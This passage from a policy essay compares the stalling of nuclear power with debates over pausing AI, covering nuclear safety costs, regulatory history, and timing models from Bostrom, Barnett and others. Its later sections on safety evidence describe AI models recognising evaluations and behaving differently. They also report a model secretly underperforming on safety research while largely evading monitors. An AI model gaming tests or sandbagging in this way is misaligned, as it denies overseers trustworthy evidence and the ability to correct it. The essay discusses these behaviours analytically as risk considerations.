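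*Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) nevertheless found that countries with nuclear power programmes were not significantly more likely to seek nuclear weapons or, if they sought them, to succeed. More than 15 countries have pursued nuclear weapons since the first power reactor opened, but only Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran and Pakistan began doing so after starting a power programme, according to *Nuclear energy programs do not increase likelihood of proliferation, study finds* (2017).

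Miller offers two explanations. Reactors attract inspectors and foreign intelligence agencies, so a secret weapons programme is easier to detect. A country with a power programme also has more to lose from sanctions.

Countries with nuclear power programmes may still be more likely to seek weapons, even though Miller found no statistically significant difference. CleanTechnica's *Self-Styled “Pro-Nuclear Environmentalists” In Denial About Connections Between Nuclear Power & Weapons* points out that, under one of Miller's definitions, they were more than twice as likely to start a weapons programme in any given year. With so few cases, that difference could be real or due to chance. Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) studied agreements to share civilian nuclear technology and reached the opposite conclusion to Miller's. It found that even training scientists or supplying power reactors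 makes a country more likely to pursue weapons and eventually get them. Countries that already want a bomb may be keener to sign such agreements, which would explain part of the link.

Kharecha and Hansen estimate that power reactors saved 76,000 lives a year in the 2000s, but their figure leaves out any effect of reactors on the risk of nuclear war. If such a war would kill 100 million people, reactors would have to raise its annual probability by only about 1 in 1,300 (76,000 ÷ 100 million) to cancel the lives they saved.

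The good record on proliferation also depends on caution. Miller attributes it largely to governments that feared the spread of weapons and so imposed inspections and threatened sanctions. This supports controlling enrichment and reprocessing, but not stopping reactors in countries that already had nuclear weapons, such as the United States.

### Which rules were worth their cost

Some rules cut the risk of a disaster cheaply. Designers adopted two of them after accidents in the 1950s, and Chernobyl's reactor met neither. The first, which followed an accident at an experimental reactor in Idaho, was that a running reactor should tend to slow down when its power rises. The second, which followed a 1957 fire at Windscale, in England, was to put several barriers between the fuel and the outside world.

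The containment building was the precaution most clearly worth its cost. It directly accounted for only 3% to 4% of the cost of an American plant, and engineers commonly estimate that large releases of radioactive material are about ten times rarer than core damage. That estimate may be optimistic, since the containments at Fukushima let radioactive material out. But leaving out containment buildings would have saved little money and might have made reactors several times more dangerous.

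Other rules cost enormous sums for each life they saved. The physicist Bernard Cohen estimated that the United States was spending $2.5 billion per life saved on making reactors safer. The figure follows from WASH-1400's meltdown rate if one assumes that an average meltdown kills 400 people. Over 40 years, a reactor would then kill:

40 × 400 ÷ 20,000 = 0.8 people

If new rules add $2 billion to the cost of a plant and prevent all of these deaths, they cost $2.5 billion per life saved ($2 billion ÷ 0.8).

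The calculation has three weaknesses. First, Lewis and colleagues thought the uncertainty in its meltdown rate was greatly understated. At Rose and Sweeting's rate of 1 in 3,700, the expected toll is 4.3 deaths and the cost is about $460 million per life. Second, the calculation ignores the financial cost of accidents. If half of all meltdowns are as expensive as Fukushima, preventing meltdowns saves about $0.9 billion per reactor over 40 years, or roughly $0.5 billion in 1990 prices. Third, if the estimated risk already reflects some of the new rules, the calculation leaves out the deaths those rules prevented.

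Even with these corrections, the price is very high compared with other ways of saving lives. After the owners of the Keystone coal plant installed scrubbers, its pollution killed about 560 fewer older people a year. At a rate of one meltdown per 3,700 reactor-years, a hundred reactors would have one every 37 years on average. Preventing them all would save fewer lives than the Keystone scrubbers did, unless the average meltdown killed more than 20,000 people.

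Regulators also focused some of their caution on the wrong risks. They made designers plan for a sudden, complete break in the main cooling pipe, but WASH-1400 found that small leaks and human error contributed much of the risk. In 1978 Lewis and colleagues complained that the NRC's research and rules did not adequately reflect this finding. Better operator training would probably have done more to prevent Three Mile Island than stronger pipe supports.

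Outright bans are the hardest kind of caution to defend, because they give up all the benefits of the safest reactors to avoid the risk from the worst. When Germany closed its nuclear plants, the reduction in accident risk was small compared with the harm from the coal power that replaced them. A ban on new plants does less harm, but it also prevents anyone from building a safer design.

### What people knew in 1975, 1980 and 1990

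In 1975, nobody had much experience with large reactors. After 300 reactor-years without a meltdown, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 100 per reactor-year, because at that rate there is a 5% chance of seeing none. Government researchers in the 1960s had calculated, using deliberately extreme assumptions, that the worst imaginable accident could kill 45,000 people. An observer could reasonably have doubted WASH-1400 and wanted stricter rules.

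The same observer also had good reason to worry about coal. A few days of smog in London in 1952 had killed thousands of people, and in 1970 the economists Lester Lave and Eugene Seskin had linked death rates in American cities to air pollution. But the number of deaths from air pollution was very uncertain, and few people outside science were thinking about the climate. In 1975 it was reasonable to be cautious about reactors, but not to treat coal as the safe alternative.

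The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island showed that a meltdown could happen within a few hundred reactor-years of American operation, and that a containment building could keep nearly all the radioactive material inside. The accident justified better training and closer attention to small leaks. That same year, a National Academy of Sciences panel estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5°C. Lewis and colleagues had already recommended that the government study the risks of other sources of electricity as carefully as it had studied reactors. Without that comparison, regulators had no good way to tell when another safety rule would do more harm than good.

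By 1990, Chernobyl had shown how dangerous a reactor without containment could be. Estimates of the accident's eventual toll varied widely, but Western countries did not use that type of reactor for power. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published its first assessment that year, so the case against coal now included climate change as well as smoke. An observer in 1990 knew that coal was killing people but could easily have underestimated how many, because the study of six American cities that persuaded many researchers that fine particles shorten lives did not appear until 1993.

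Given what people knew at the time, the demand for containment and better-trained operators was not excessive. The most expensive American rules of the 1970s probably were excessive, at least where the alternative was coal, although regulators had a reasonable excuse because the risk of meltdowns was then so uncertain. Italy's decision to shut working plants after Chernobyl was harder to justify, and Germany's after 2011 was harder still, because by then researchers had measured the deaths from coal and governments had accepted the danger to the climate.

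## How the case is used in arguments about AI

People who want faster AI development cite nuclear power as a warning, while some who want a pause cite it as encouragement. The warning usually takes a sentence or two, but the full argument has four premises about reactors and a conclusion about AI.

| Step in the argument | Support from the history of nuclear power |
|---|---|
| 1. Nuclear power was safe enough. | Strong where the alternative was coal, weaker where it was gas |
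| 2. Evidence of this was available at the time. | Weak in 1975, better in 1990, strong by 2011 |
| 3. Society withheld it anyway, out of caution. | Strong for Italy and Germany; in the United States, caution probably caused 20% to 60% of the cancellations |
| 4. Withholding it did more harm than accepting it would have, and the harm was harder to see. | Strong where coal filled the gap, though the number of deaths is very uncertain |
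| 5. So society could also withhold an aligned AI system, at great cost. | Shows that such a mistake is possible, but not how likely it is |

The word "could" makes the conclusion modest. Germany's closures show that a rich democracy with good scientists can turn down a technology that would have saved lives. But the nuclear case can't show that a particular AI system is aligned, so anyone who claims that society is already withholding aligned AI needs separate evidence.

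The argument also starts from a technology that turned out well. We know the death rate of nuclear power because hundreds of reactors ran for decades. Someone who started from asbestos, which builders kept using for decades while it killed people, would draw the opposite lesson.

### Advocates of faster AI

The investor Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of Netscape, makes the argument bluntly in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). He writes that people invented the precautionary principle, roughly the idea that a new technology should be shown to be safe before it spreads, to stop nuclear power. He calls this "perhaps the most catastrophic mistake in Western society in my lifetime". On AI he writes, "We believe any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and he describes the preventable deaths as a form of murder.

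Andreessen expanded on this in an interview with the writer James Pethokoukis (*My long read Q&A with Marc Andreessen on the importance of techno-optimism*). Pethokoukis said that some opponents of nuclear power now also want to pause AI. Andreessen replied that President Nixon had planned a thousand new reactors by 1980, but also created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which then approved no new plant for 40 years.

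This history is exaggerated. A thousand large reactors would generate about 8,000 TWh a year, twice what the United States uses today. The NRC also licensed dozens of reactors that utilities finished after the Three Mile Island accident. It approved no new projects for so long partly because utilities had stopped proposing them.

A bigger problem with Andreessen's claim about AI is that slowing AI increases deaths only if faster AI would save more people than it killed, which is the main point in dispute.

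The economist John Quiggin (2023) thinks Andreessen chose the wrong technology. He points out that new reactors have barely kept pace with closures, while the world adds about 400 GW of solar panels a year, roughly the capacity of all its reactors. A gigawatt of solar panels generates much less electricity over a year than a gigawatt of reactors, but solar power has become far cheaper. After some early government support, markets have driven most of its growth. Quiggin's example shows that another technology can eventually make up for one that society turned down. But solar power was far too expensive to replace coal in the 1980s, so it came too late for the people who died of coal pollution then.

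The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, then working on AI safety at OpenAI, makes a more careful argument in *Should GPT exist?*, a response to people who wanted to shut down chatbots in early 2023. He writes that anti-nuclear activists of the 1970s and 1980s felt certain they were saving the world from meltdowns, radioactive waste and nuclear weapons, but that by making reactors slow and expensive to build, they forced the world to burn more fossil fuel: "They weren't saving the human future; they were destroying it."

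One of Aaronson's readers defended the activists, commenting that many of them must have expected oil and other fossil fuels to run out soon. If so, they were wrong about the alternative to nuclear power as well as about reactors.

Aaronson blames the activists for their certainty and applies the same standard to confident predictions about AI, both hopeful and frightening. He jokes that the activists may turn out to have saved civilisation, if global warming prevents an ice age. His lesson also counts against anyone who is certain that an AI system is safe. Aaronson recommends waiting for evidence of real harm before restricting chatbots. That made sense for the systems of 2023, but it would be risky for a system whose first serious failure could be a disaster.

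### Would a temporary pause end?

Matthew Barnett uses Germany to argue that a temporary pause in AI could become permanent. Barnett (2023), in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, puts the chance of an indefinite pause at between 10% and 50%. By this he means legal restrictions that have no fixed end date and hold back the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years. He describes three ways it could happen, two of which come from nuclear power:

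- Governments could ban advanced AI outright, as many have banned human cloning.
- They could begin with a short pause and keep extending it. After Fukushima, Germany announced a three-month moratorium on its oldest reactors, which became part of a complete phase-out.
- They could tighten the rules until nobody can afford to comply. Barnett thinks this is roughly what happened to new reactors in the United States.

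Barnett gives two reasons to expect governments to extend an AI pause. Nobody knows how to prove that an AI system is safe, so a government that waits for proof may wait for decades. Computer chips would also keep improving during the pause, so AI could advance suddenly once it ended. That prospect would make governments more reluctant to end it.

But several other moratoriums did end. Barnett himself mentions the 1974 pause in research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. In nuclear power, the NRC's freeze on operating licences after Three Mile Island lasted only ten months. Japan's shutdown after Fukushima lasted much longer, but the country has since restarted many of its reactors.

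Germany differed from these cases because it already had a strong anti-nuclear movement, and an earlier government had decided in 2000 to close every reactor. The moratorium gave politicians an occasion to return to that policy. This suggests that a pause is most likely to become permanent where many people already want it to, and where nobody has said in advance what evidence would end it. Barnett mainly objects to an indefinite pause, and is uncertain whether a brief one would do more good than harm.

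### Evidence that a technology can be stopped

Jeffrey Heninger wrote AI Impacts' case study of nuclear power while looking for valuable technologies that societies had turned down. Such examples count against the claim, often made, that nobody can stop AI because any company or country that gave it up would lose too much. AI Impacts lists among its conclusions that "Technological development is not inevitable." That encourages people who want a pause, even though Heninger estimates that turning down nuclear power causes thousands of deaths a year.

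Heninger (2023), in *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, uses nuclear power to answer Barnett. Barnett argues that a pause lasting more than a few decades would probably require a worldwide police state, because computing keeps getting cheaper. Suppose a ban made computer hardware 11 times as expensive. If the price of computing halves every two to three years, it returns to its old level after about 3.5 halvings:

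log₂(11) ≈ 3.5, and 3.5 × 2 to 3 years ≈ 7 to 10 years

After that, more and more people could afford to train a powerful system in secret.

In 1973 the Atomic Energy Commission forecast that reactors would supply 55.8% of American electricity by 2000, but they supplied about 20%. Heninger asks what someone in 1978 would have thought if told that no American nuclear plant started from then on would be completed until 2023. That person might have guessed that a war, an economic collapse or a dictatorship was coming. In Heninger's account, the cause was tighter rules, which made new plants uneconomic. The rest of the economy kept growing.

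He expects something similar if governments restrict AI. Money and skilled people would move to other industries, so the improvements that make AI cheaper to train would slow too. Innovation depends on a few cities with the right mix of people, money and laws, and it usually doesn't simply move abroad when one country regulates it.

The United States stopped starting new reactors for decades without becoming a police state, which supports Heninger. But other countries, above all China, kept building them, which supports Barnett. A pause that works only in some countries is not enough for anyone who fears that a single dangerous AI system anywhere could cause a catastrophe. Heninger says that most of his examples lasted about 50 years, so they offer little evidence about a pause of several centuries.

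His colleague Rick Korzekwa gives another reason for doubt in AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, which compares nuclear power with two other cases. He points out that much of a reactor's benefit is cleaner air, which a utility can't charge for. Utilities may therefore have had less to gain from reactors than society did, which would have made them easier to stop. AI companies can probably keep more of the value they create, which gives them stronger reasons to resist restrictions.

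Advocates of faster AI and supporters of a pause therefore agree that if regulation did stop nuclear power in the United States, it could probably also slow AI there. They disagree about whether slowing AI would be good, which depends on how dangerous AI is.

### Did over-regulation kill nuclear power?

People debating AI often reduce this history to the slogan that over-regulation killed nuclear power and shouldn't be allowed to kill AI. Even some supporters of nuclear power think this is misleading. They object that regulation was only one cause of the stall, and that a guaranteed electricity price might do more for new reactors today than looser rules would.

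Others reply that the slogan is about the past. Regulation could have done much of the damage in the 1970s even if repealing it now would not bring back the experienced builders and suppliers a country has lost.

Both sides are partly right, since caution explains a significant share of the American cancellations but not enough to say that it "killed" nuclear power. Even careful writers sometimes claim more than the evidence supports. Korzekwa, for example, attributes a tenfold rise in American construction costs to safety oversight.

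More research may not settle the question, because only about 30 countries have built reactors and the causes work together. France may have kept building because it had little oil of its own, a strong central government and an existing nuclear weapons programme. If it needed all three, it makes little sense to ask what percentage of its success came from each.

The slogan also looks weaker when applied to AI in detail. Governments would have to change the rules so often that companies abandoned training runs partway through. Costs would rise until AI could no longer compete with human workers. Skilled staff would then leave, and repealing the rules would not bring them back. Each step is possible, but few people who use the slogan seem to have the whole sequence in mind.

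Medicine may offer a clearer example of excess caution. In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine quickly. Korzekwa writes that such trials might have brought covid vaccines into use more than a month earlier and saved many thousands of lives. Researchers ran the first covid challenge trial only after regulators had approved several vaccines tested in the usual way. The obstacle was mainly ethical concern, enforced by review boards, so there is less need than with nuclear power to separate the effects of caution from those of interest rates, falling demand and bad management.

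### Nuclear regulation as a model for AI

Some researchers draw the opposite lesson and want to protect or copy nuclear safety rules. In a report for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, Guerra and Khlaaf (2025) object to weakening those rules to power data centres. AI companies have asked for between 5 and 50 GW of additional power by 2028, and the US government has cited competition in AI as a reason to build reactors faster. One of President Trump's May 2025 orders requires the NRC to decide on any new reactor within 18 months, even if its safety features have no track record.

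Guerra and Khlaaf argue that officials are using a supposed AI arms race to discard safety limits that survived the real arms race of the Cold War. They defend the linear no-threshold model, ALARA and the NRC's independence. They also argue that AI companies and the Defense Department should not decide how much risk is acceptable, because that depends partly on public values.

Their strongest argument is their defence of the linear model, which they say has broad international support among scientists. Korzekwa's impression is that most scientists reject it, but even the NRC's 2026 proposal keeps it. Their case for ALARA is weaker, because the rule put no clear limit on spending.

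Guerra and Khlaaf also warn that an accident caused by haste could make the public distrust nuclear power permanently. People who regret the stall should take this seriously, given what Chernobyl did to public opinion. Similarly, if companies release an unsafe AI system that does serious harm, governments may later hold back aligned systems. Some caution early on can prevent this.

Academics mostly treat nuclear regulation as something to learn from. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Most are about weapons, arms races or international agencies. Those on domestic safety rules often recommend copying parts of the nuclear system, such as a single outside regulator or a requirement that developers show in advance that certain risks are below a fixed limit. Hatz describes this group as quite optimistic.

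Hatz does not identify the stall as a theme. One reason may be that the search covered journal articles, preprints and policy reports, using terms such as "arms control" and "nonproliferation". It did not cover blog posts and manifestos, where people most often bring up the stall. But the omission also suggests that researchers who propose an NRC for AI and critics of the NRC seldom engage with each other's arguments. The researchers should explain how an NRC for AI would avoid the constant rule changes of the 1970s, and the critics should explain what would have prevented accidents without the NRC.

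Hatz argues that a historical comparison can be useful even when the two technologies are very different. It can supply concepts, identify specific mistakes to avoid, and make ambitious policies easier to discuss. The nuclear stall does the first two. It supplies the concept of a regulatory ratchet, and it shows that changing the rules for half-finished projects is especially expensive.

A comparison can't show what would have happened otherwise, and one case can't establish a probability. The stall provides a little more evidence than a single case would, because France, Germany, South Korea and the United States made different choices. But these countries also influenced one another and reacted to the same accidents, so they aren't four independent tests.

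### Parallels that hold

**Deaths from delay are harder to see than deaths from accidents.** The Japanese government knows the identity of the one worker whose death it attributed to radiation from Fukushima, but nobody can name anyone who died because a utility burned coal instead of building a reactor. Andreessen describes this difference with a phrase from the 19th-century French economist Frédéric Bastiat, "the seen and the unseen". If an aligned AI system could have helped find a cure for a disease, the patients who died while governments withheld the system would be just as hard to identify. But unseen deaths are also easy to exaggerate. Published estimates of the stall's toll vary enormously, and estimates of lives lost to slower AI would rest on even less data.

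**Regulators take the blame for accidents but not for delay.** Korzekwa considers this one of the main reasons they can block a technology worth billions of dollars. A simple calculation shows how much it can matter. Suppose a technology has a probability p of being unsafe. It would save B lives if safe and cost H lives if unsafe. Accepting it saves lives on average if:

(1 − p) × B > p × H, or p < B ÷ (B + H)

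If B and H are equal, society should accept the technology whenever the risk that it is unsafe is below 50%. Suppose regulators take full blame for deaths they allow but get only a tenth of the credit for lives they save. Their limit is then 0.1 ÷ 1.1, or about 9%, so they would reject every technology with a risk between 9% and 50%, even though accepting it would save lives on average. Korzekwa sees no reason why the public would judge AI differently, but is unsure whether AI regulators will face the same incentives, since governments can still choose how to design those agencies.

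**Rules tighten more easily than they loosen.** A single accident can justify a new requirement, but removing one takes evidence that it was never needed and someone to take responsibility if things go wrong. The NRC took about 50 years to propose dropping ALARA, and Italy took nearly 40 to begin reversing its first vote against nuclear power. Rules can be loosened eventually, but very slowly. Because AI changes so fast, even a few years' delay could matter a great deal.

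**Skills and supply chains decay when work stops.** Heninger notes that even recent reactors use designs from before 1970. China's experimental molten salt reactor, which produces 2 megawatts of heat, is based on a 7-megawatt American one that ran from 1965 to 1969. Korzekwa adds that building fewer reactors slowed learning about safety as well as cost. Holding back AI systems could likewise leave researchers with less experience of how those systems fail in ordinary use. It is unclear how much would be lost, because a company can keep testing a system without releasing it, whereas a utility can't learn much from a reactor it never builds.

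**One dramatic accident can change policy in distant countries.** Chernobyl led Italy to close its nuclear plants, although none used the Soviet design. Fukushima led Germany to close reactors that were not at risk from tsunamis. Korzekwa argues that Chernobyl was a good reason to design reactors responsibly, but much of the public took it as a reason to have none. A serious accident with one company's AI system could similarly lead governments to restrict every company's systems, including those without the same fault.

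But accidents don't have this effect everywhere. France kept its reactors after both. Korzekwa isn't sure how much such events change people's minds and how much they give existing opponents a memorable example to cite.

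## Where the comparison with withholding aligned AI fails

Several differences between nuclear power and AI make caution about AI easier to defend than caution about reactors, though some make delay more harmful. According to Hatz, critics of the nuclear analogy point out that AI has uses throughout the economy, that it is digital and hard to detect, that private groups do much of the research, that experts disagree about the risks, and that development is fast and uncertain. Those critics mostly have nuclear weapons in mind. Between AI and power reactors, the most important difference is the size of the worst case.

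### How bad the worst case is

A reactor accident harms one region, and the rest of the world recovers. A toll of 60,000 deaths from Chernobyl would be smaller than the 76,000 lives that Kharecha and Hansen think reactors saved in an average year of the 2000s. If people lost control of a very powerful AI system, it could kill everyone, or leave the survivors with no way to take control back. Engineers made reactors safer by studying each accident, but nobody could learn from an AI accident that killed everyone.

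Physics limits how much harm a reactor can do, which is why researchers in the 1960s could estimate that the worst accident would kill 45,000 people. Nobody has calculated a comparable limit for AI. This difference matters even though defenders of the comparison can fairly point out that opponents of nuclear power also feared for the whole world, and that anyone can delay any technology by imagining a bad enough disaster.

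### What a year's delay costs and saves

Suppose, generously, that an aligned AI system could prevent all of the roughly 60 million deaths in the world each year. Delaying it by a year then costs 60 million lives. If the delay lowers the probability that AI kills everyone by d, it saves an expected d × 8 billion lives, counting only people now alive. The delay pays if:

d > 60 million ÷ 8 billion = 0.75 percentage points

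Put another way, extinction would cancel 133 years of the greatest life-saving benefit that AI could bring. Whether a year of safety work can lower the risk by 0.75 points depends on how large the risk is to begin with:

| Chance that releasing the AI now kills everyone | Share of that risk a year's delay must remove |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5% |
| 10% | 7.5% |
| 2% | 37.5% |
| 0.5% | Impossible |

Two people can value lives in the same way and still disagree about whether to delay, because they estimate the risk differently. Someone who puts the risk at 10% should wait if a year's work would remove about a thirteenth of it, but someone who puts it at 0.5% should not wait at all.

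The threshold would be lower under less generous assumptions about AI's benefits. If AI prevented only a tenth of deaths, it would fall to 0.075 points. If AI cured diseases without slowing ageing, the people it saved would have fewer years left than the average person. If they had 20 years left instead of 40, the threshold measured in life-years would be about half as high. Other research would also find some of the cures during the delay, which would lower the threshold further.

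Long delays have to reduce the risk by much more to be justified. A ten-year pause must lower it by 7.5 percentage points. If the pause halved a risk of 2%, it would save an expected 80 million lives but could result in up to 600 million deaths.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a formal model of competing AI laboratories, measures the same trade-off by how much each additional month of delay lowers the cumulative hazard. A value of 1% a month means that one more month lowers it by 0.01. The threshold above is only about 0.06% a month.

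### Bostrom's case for a short delay

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues in detail that long delays in building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would usually do more harm than good. Nick Bostrom is a philosopher whose earlier work helped make extinction risk from AI a serious subject. In this paper he considers only what would be best for people already alive. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal, since about 170,000 people die every day.

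In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average. A successful superintelligence would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it has a probability x of killing everyone at once, launching is better than never launching when:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or x < 97%

If superintelligence added only 20 years to life expectancy, the limit would be 33%. Both figures compare launching now with never launching, so they don't show whether waiting would be better.

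A second model deals with waiting. It has three main assumptions:

- Before the launch, people die at a constant rate m₀ of 1/40, or 2.5% a year. After a successful launch, the rate m₁ is 1/1,400.
- A launch today would kill everyone with probability p₀.
- Safety work lowers that probability by a fixed percentage each year, so after t years it is p₀ × e^(−rt).

The wait that gives people the longest expected lives is:

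t = (1/r) × ln[p₀ × (m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]

If this is negative, the model recommends launching at once. Suppose that the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, so that r is 0.1054:

t = (1/0.1054) × ln(0.2 × 0.1304 ÷ 0.0243) ≈ 0.67 years, or eight months

Waits are short when safety work is very fast, because it is soon finished, and when it is very slow, because waiting achieves little. They are longest when safety work moves at an intermediate speed and the initial risk is high.

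The death rate in this model is too high for judging short delays. A rate of 2.5% a year would mean 200 million deaths a year among 8 billion people, more than three times the 62 million implied by Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 a day. People do have about 40 years left on average, but most of their deaths will come late in that period, and a constant rate moves many of them forward. Putting the real rate of about 0.75% into the same formula changes the results:

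| Initial risk | Yearly fall in risk | Best wait at 2.5% deaths a year | Best wait at 0.75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | None | None |
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 11 years |
| 50% | 10% | 9 years | 20 years |
| 5% | 50% | 7 months | 2.4 years |
| 20% | 50% | 2.6 years | 4.4 years |

The longest waits in the last column are somewhat too long, because people alive today will die at a higher rate as they age. Even so, the case for launching within months at a 20% risk depends heavily on the inflated death rate.

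Bostrom tries many variations. If people value each future year 3% less than the one before, the eight-month wait grows to 2.6 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the wait disappears. Adding a moderate aversion to gambling with one's life brings it back to about a year. With all three assumptions and an initial risk of 50%, the optimal wait is more than eight years, and launching then carries a 21% chance of killing everyone.

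Bostrom's most realistic version of the model assumes that researchers learn fastest once they have the finished system to study. Risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first four months or so, 25% a year for the next year, and more slowly after that. If such a system is five years away and the initial risk is 20%, the best pause after its completion is usually between four and nine months. If developers can also choose how fast to build the system, the best choice in the model is often to speed up before pausing.

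Even under this argument for haste, it is therefore best to withhold a finished system for a while. Bostrom says his models don't support any particular policy, and he lists many ways a pause could go wrong. It could come too early and discredit later ones, drive the work into military programmes or less careful countries, or become a permanent ban. He thinks it is less risky for the leading developer to pause and use its lead for safety work, because that pause ends when a competitor catches up. But he thinks any lead is only a few months.

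### Replies to Bostrom

The main objection is that people care about more than their own lifespans. In a debate about *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit pointed out that ordinary people want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, argued that by the paper's reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's survival on a tiny chance of immortality.

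Bostrom answered that he sees this moral view as only one part of a wider view, and wanted to work out what that part implies. He also argued that governments behave more as if they served their present citizens than as if they served everyone who might ever live.

Most people probably hold a view between these positions, and even a slightly different view from Bostrom's changes his results. One participant in the debate reran the model on the assumption that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. Every launch came at least four years later. With an initial risk of 20% falling by 10% a year, the wait grew from eight months to 11 years. Life expectancy fell from 1,120 years to 1,008, while the risk at launch, calculated with the model's formula, fell from 19% to 6%. The participant also found that one of the published waits, 14 years, should have been 31.

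Giving future generations full weight changes the answer far more. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Barnett cites Bostrom's own earlier calculation that cutting extinction risk by one percentage point could justify a delay of over 10 million years. If only people alive today count, the same reduction justifies a delay of about 16 months. Barnett thinks the longer figure depends on weak assumptions, such as the assumption that nothing would be lost if different people replaced everyone alive today.

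Even people who count all future generations have a reason not to wait forever, because something else could destroy civilisation in the meantime. In Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, the best time to launch depends on how that danger compares with the gains from further safety work. If other catastrophes have a 0.1% chance of ending civilisation each year, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by more than about 0.1 percentage points. Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational to accept a risk of a few percent, and found that people who care mainly about their own survival should accept an even higher risk.

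In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence, and he doubts that they would. He expects most people would find it absurd to accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. Consent is hard to apply evenly, though, because people who would die during a delay haven't agreed to the delay either.

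### Evidence that the technology is safe

Reactors have run for some 20,000 reactor-years, and their physics is well understood. That record is too short to establish how often meltdowns happen, but it rules out the worst of what people feared from ordinary operation. A reactor also behaves the same way whether or not an inspector is present.

An AI system may behave differently when it detects a test. Häggström notes that research, some of it by the AI company Anthropic, suggests that current systems are beginning to understand their own situation in this way. The system cards that companies published with new models in 2026 describe more signs that models know when they are being evaluated, and some models that are better than earlier ones at evading monitors.

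Each new model is also a different system, so a good record for one is only weak evidence about the next. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. The company's monitors mostly missed this, and an earlier model had shown almost no such tendency. Researchers are developing tools that read a model's internal activity, which could eventually make its outward behaviour less important as evidence. But Anthropic's team wrote in December 2026 that these tools were not yet reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

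A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new system is misaligned. An aligned system always passes the safety test, and a misaligned one passes with probability q. After the system passes, the chance that it is misaligned is:

0.2q ÷ (0.2q + 0.8)

If the test catches nine out of ten misaligned systems, q is 0.1 and a pass lowers the chance that a system is misaligned from 20% to 2.4%. If nine out of ten instead recognise the test and behave well, q is 0.9 and a pass lowers the chance only to 18%. Repeating the test adds little, because a system that recognises it once will probably recognise it again.

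In one of Bostrom's models, a system with, say, a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe fails each safety test 30% of the time, so a few tests usually expose the most dangerous systems. This assumption is too optimistic if the most dangerous systems are also the best at recognising tests. Even so, Bostrom is right that developers should decide when to launch based on test results instead of fixing a date in advance.

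A company or government deciding whether to withhold a real AI system has to infer from imperfect evidence whether it is aligned. Calling the choice "withholding aligned AI" hides this difficulty by assuming the system is aligned, and on that assumption withholding it is almost bound to look like a mistake. We can call some nuclear caution excessive because the reactors ran for decades and we know what happened. But if a government withholds an AI system, it may never find out whether that system was aligned.

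A defender can reply that regulators in 1975 also had to decide without much of a record. They did, which makes the early years of nuclear power a better comparison for AI than Germany's closures in 2011. Developers can also run an AI system through millions of tests cheaply and without endangering a town, which nobody can do with a reactor. Barnett adds that the AI systems of 2023 already followed most of the nuances of human morality, contrary to some early predictions. All of this is useful evidence about ordinary behaviour, but weaker evidence about what a system would do given a real opportunity to escape control, because developers can't safely give it one.

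### Copies that fail together

When the Chernobyl reactor exploded, reactors elsewhere kept running. But a company may run thousands of copies of one AI model, all with the same flaws, so many could fail at once. Suppose 1,000 copies each have a 1% chance of a dangerous failure this year. If the failures are independent, about ten copies fail, and engineers can learn from the first. If a shared flaw causes every failure under the same conditions, there is a 99% chance that no copy fails and a 1% chance that all 1,000 fail together.

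Shared flaws also make a good safety record less informative. Running a thousand copies of one model safely in similar conditions provides little more evidence than running one, whereas a thousand reactors that run safely for a year provide a thousand reactor-years of evidence.

Nuclear plants can also have several parts fail from the same cause, as Fukushima's backup generators did. Identical copies of an AI model have an advantage, because a company that finds a flaw in one knows the others have it too. It can correct or switch off every copy on its own computers within hours, whereas modifying a fleet of reactors takes years. It can't do this for models people have already downloaded. On balance, shared flaws are a reason for more caution before a release, especially one that can't be reversed.

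This is more pressing for AI because it spreads faster. Reactors take years to build, so countries had only a modest number of large ones when the Three Mile Island accident revealed weaknesses in how operators ran them. A new AI model can reach hundreds of millions of people within months, before anyone has seen how it fails. Companies can release a model in stages to gain some time to find its failures, if competitive pressure doesn't prevent it.

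### Whether a stall would last

A utility that gave up on reactors in 1980 could burn coal and stay in business. A company that stops developing AI may lose its customers to one that continues, and a country that stops may fear falling behind militarily. A decades-long stall is therefore less likely for AI than it was for nuclear power, which weakens the warning about excess caution. The same competition also makes developers more likely to release a system before they know whether it is safe.

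Barnett compares the problem to tax havens. Governments agree that they would gain from closing them, but the havens survive because each small country that acts as one profits from it. A country could gain far more from breaking an agreement on AI.

Technical progress would also weaken any restriction over time. The previous section described a ban that made computer hardware 11 times as expensive. Falling hardware prices would cancel that increase in 7 to 10 years. Barnett cites an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given result in image recognition every nine months. If AI algorithms in general improved that fast while hardware prices halved every two and a half years, the cost of a given result would halve about 1.7 times a year, and the ban would lose its effect in about two years. Progress would probably slow under a ban, as Heninger expects, but governments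 would still have to keep tightening the ban.

Partial slowdowns also achieve less than one might expect. Suppose that laboratories' research capacity doubles every year and that powerful AI would arrive in three years. If progress is proportional to research effort, the formula in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* gives the arrival time T after laboratories cut their effort by half:

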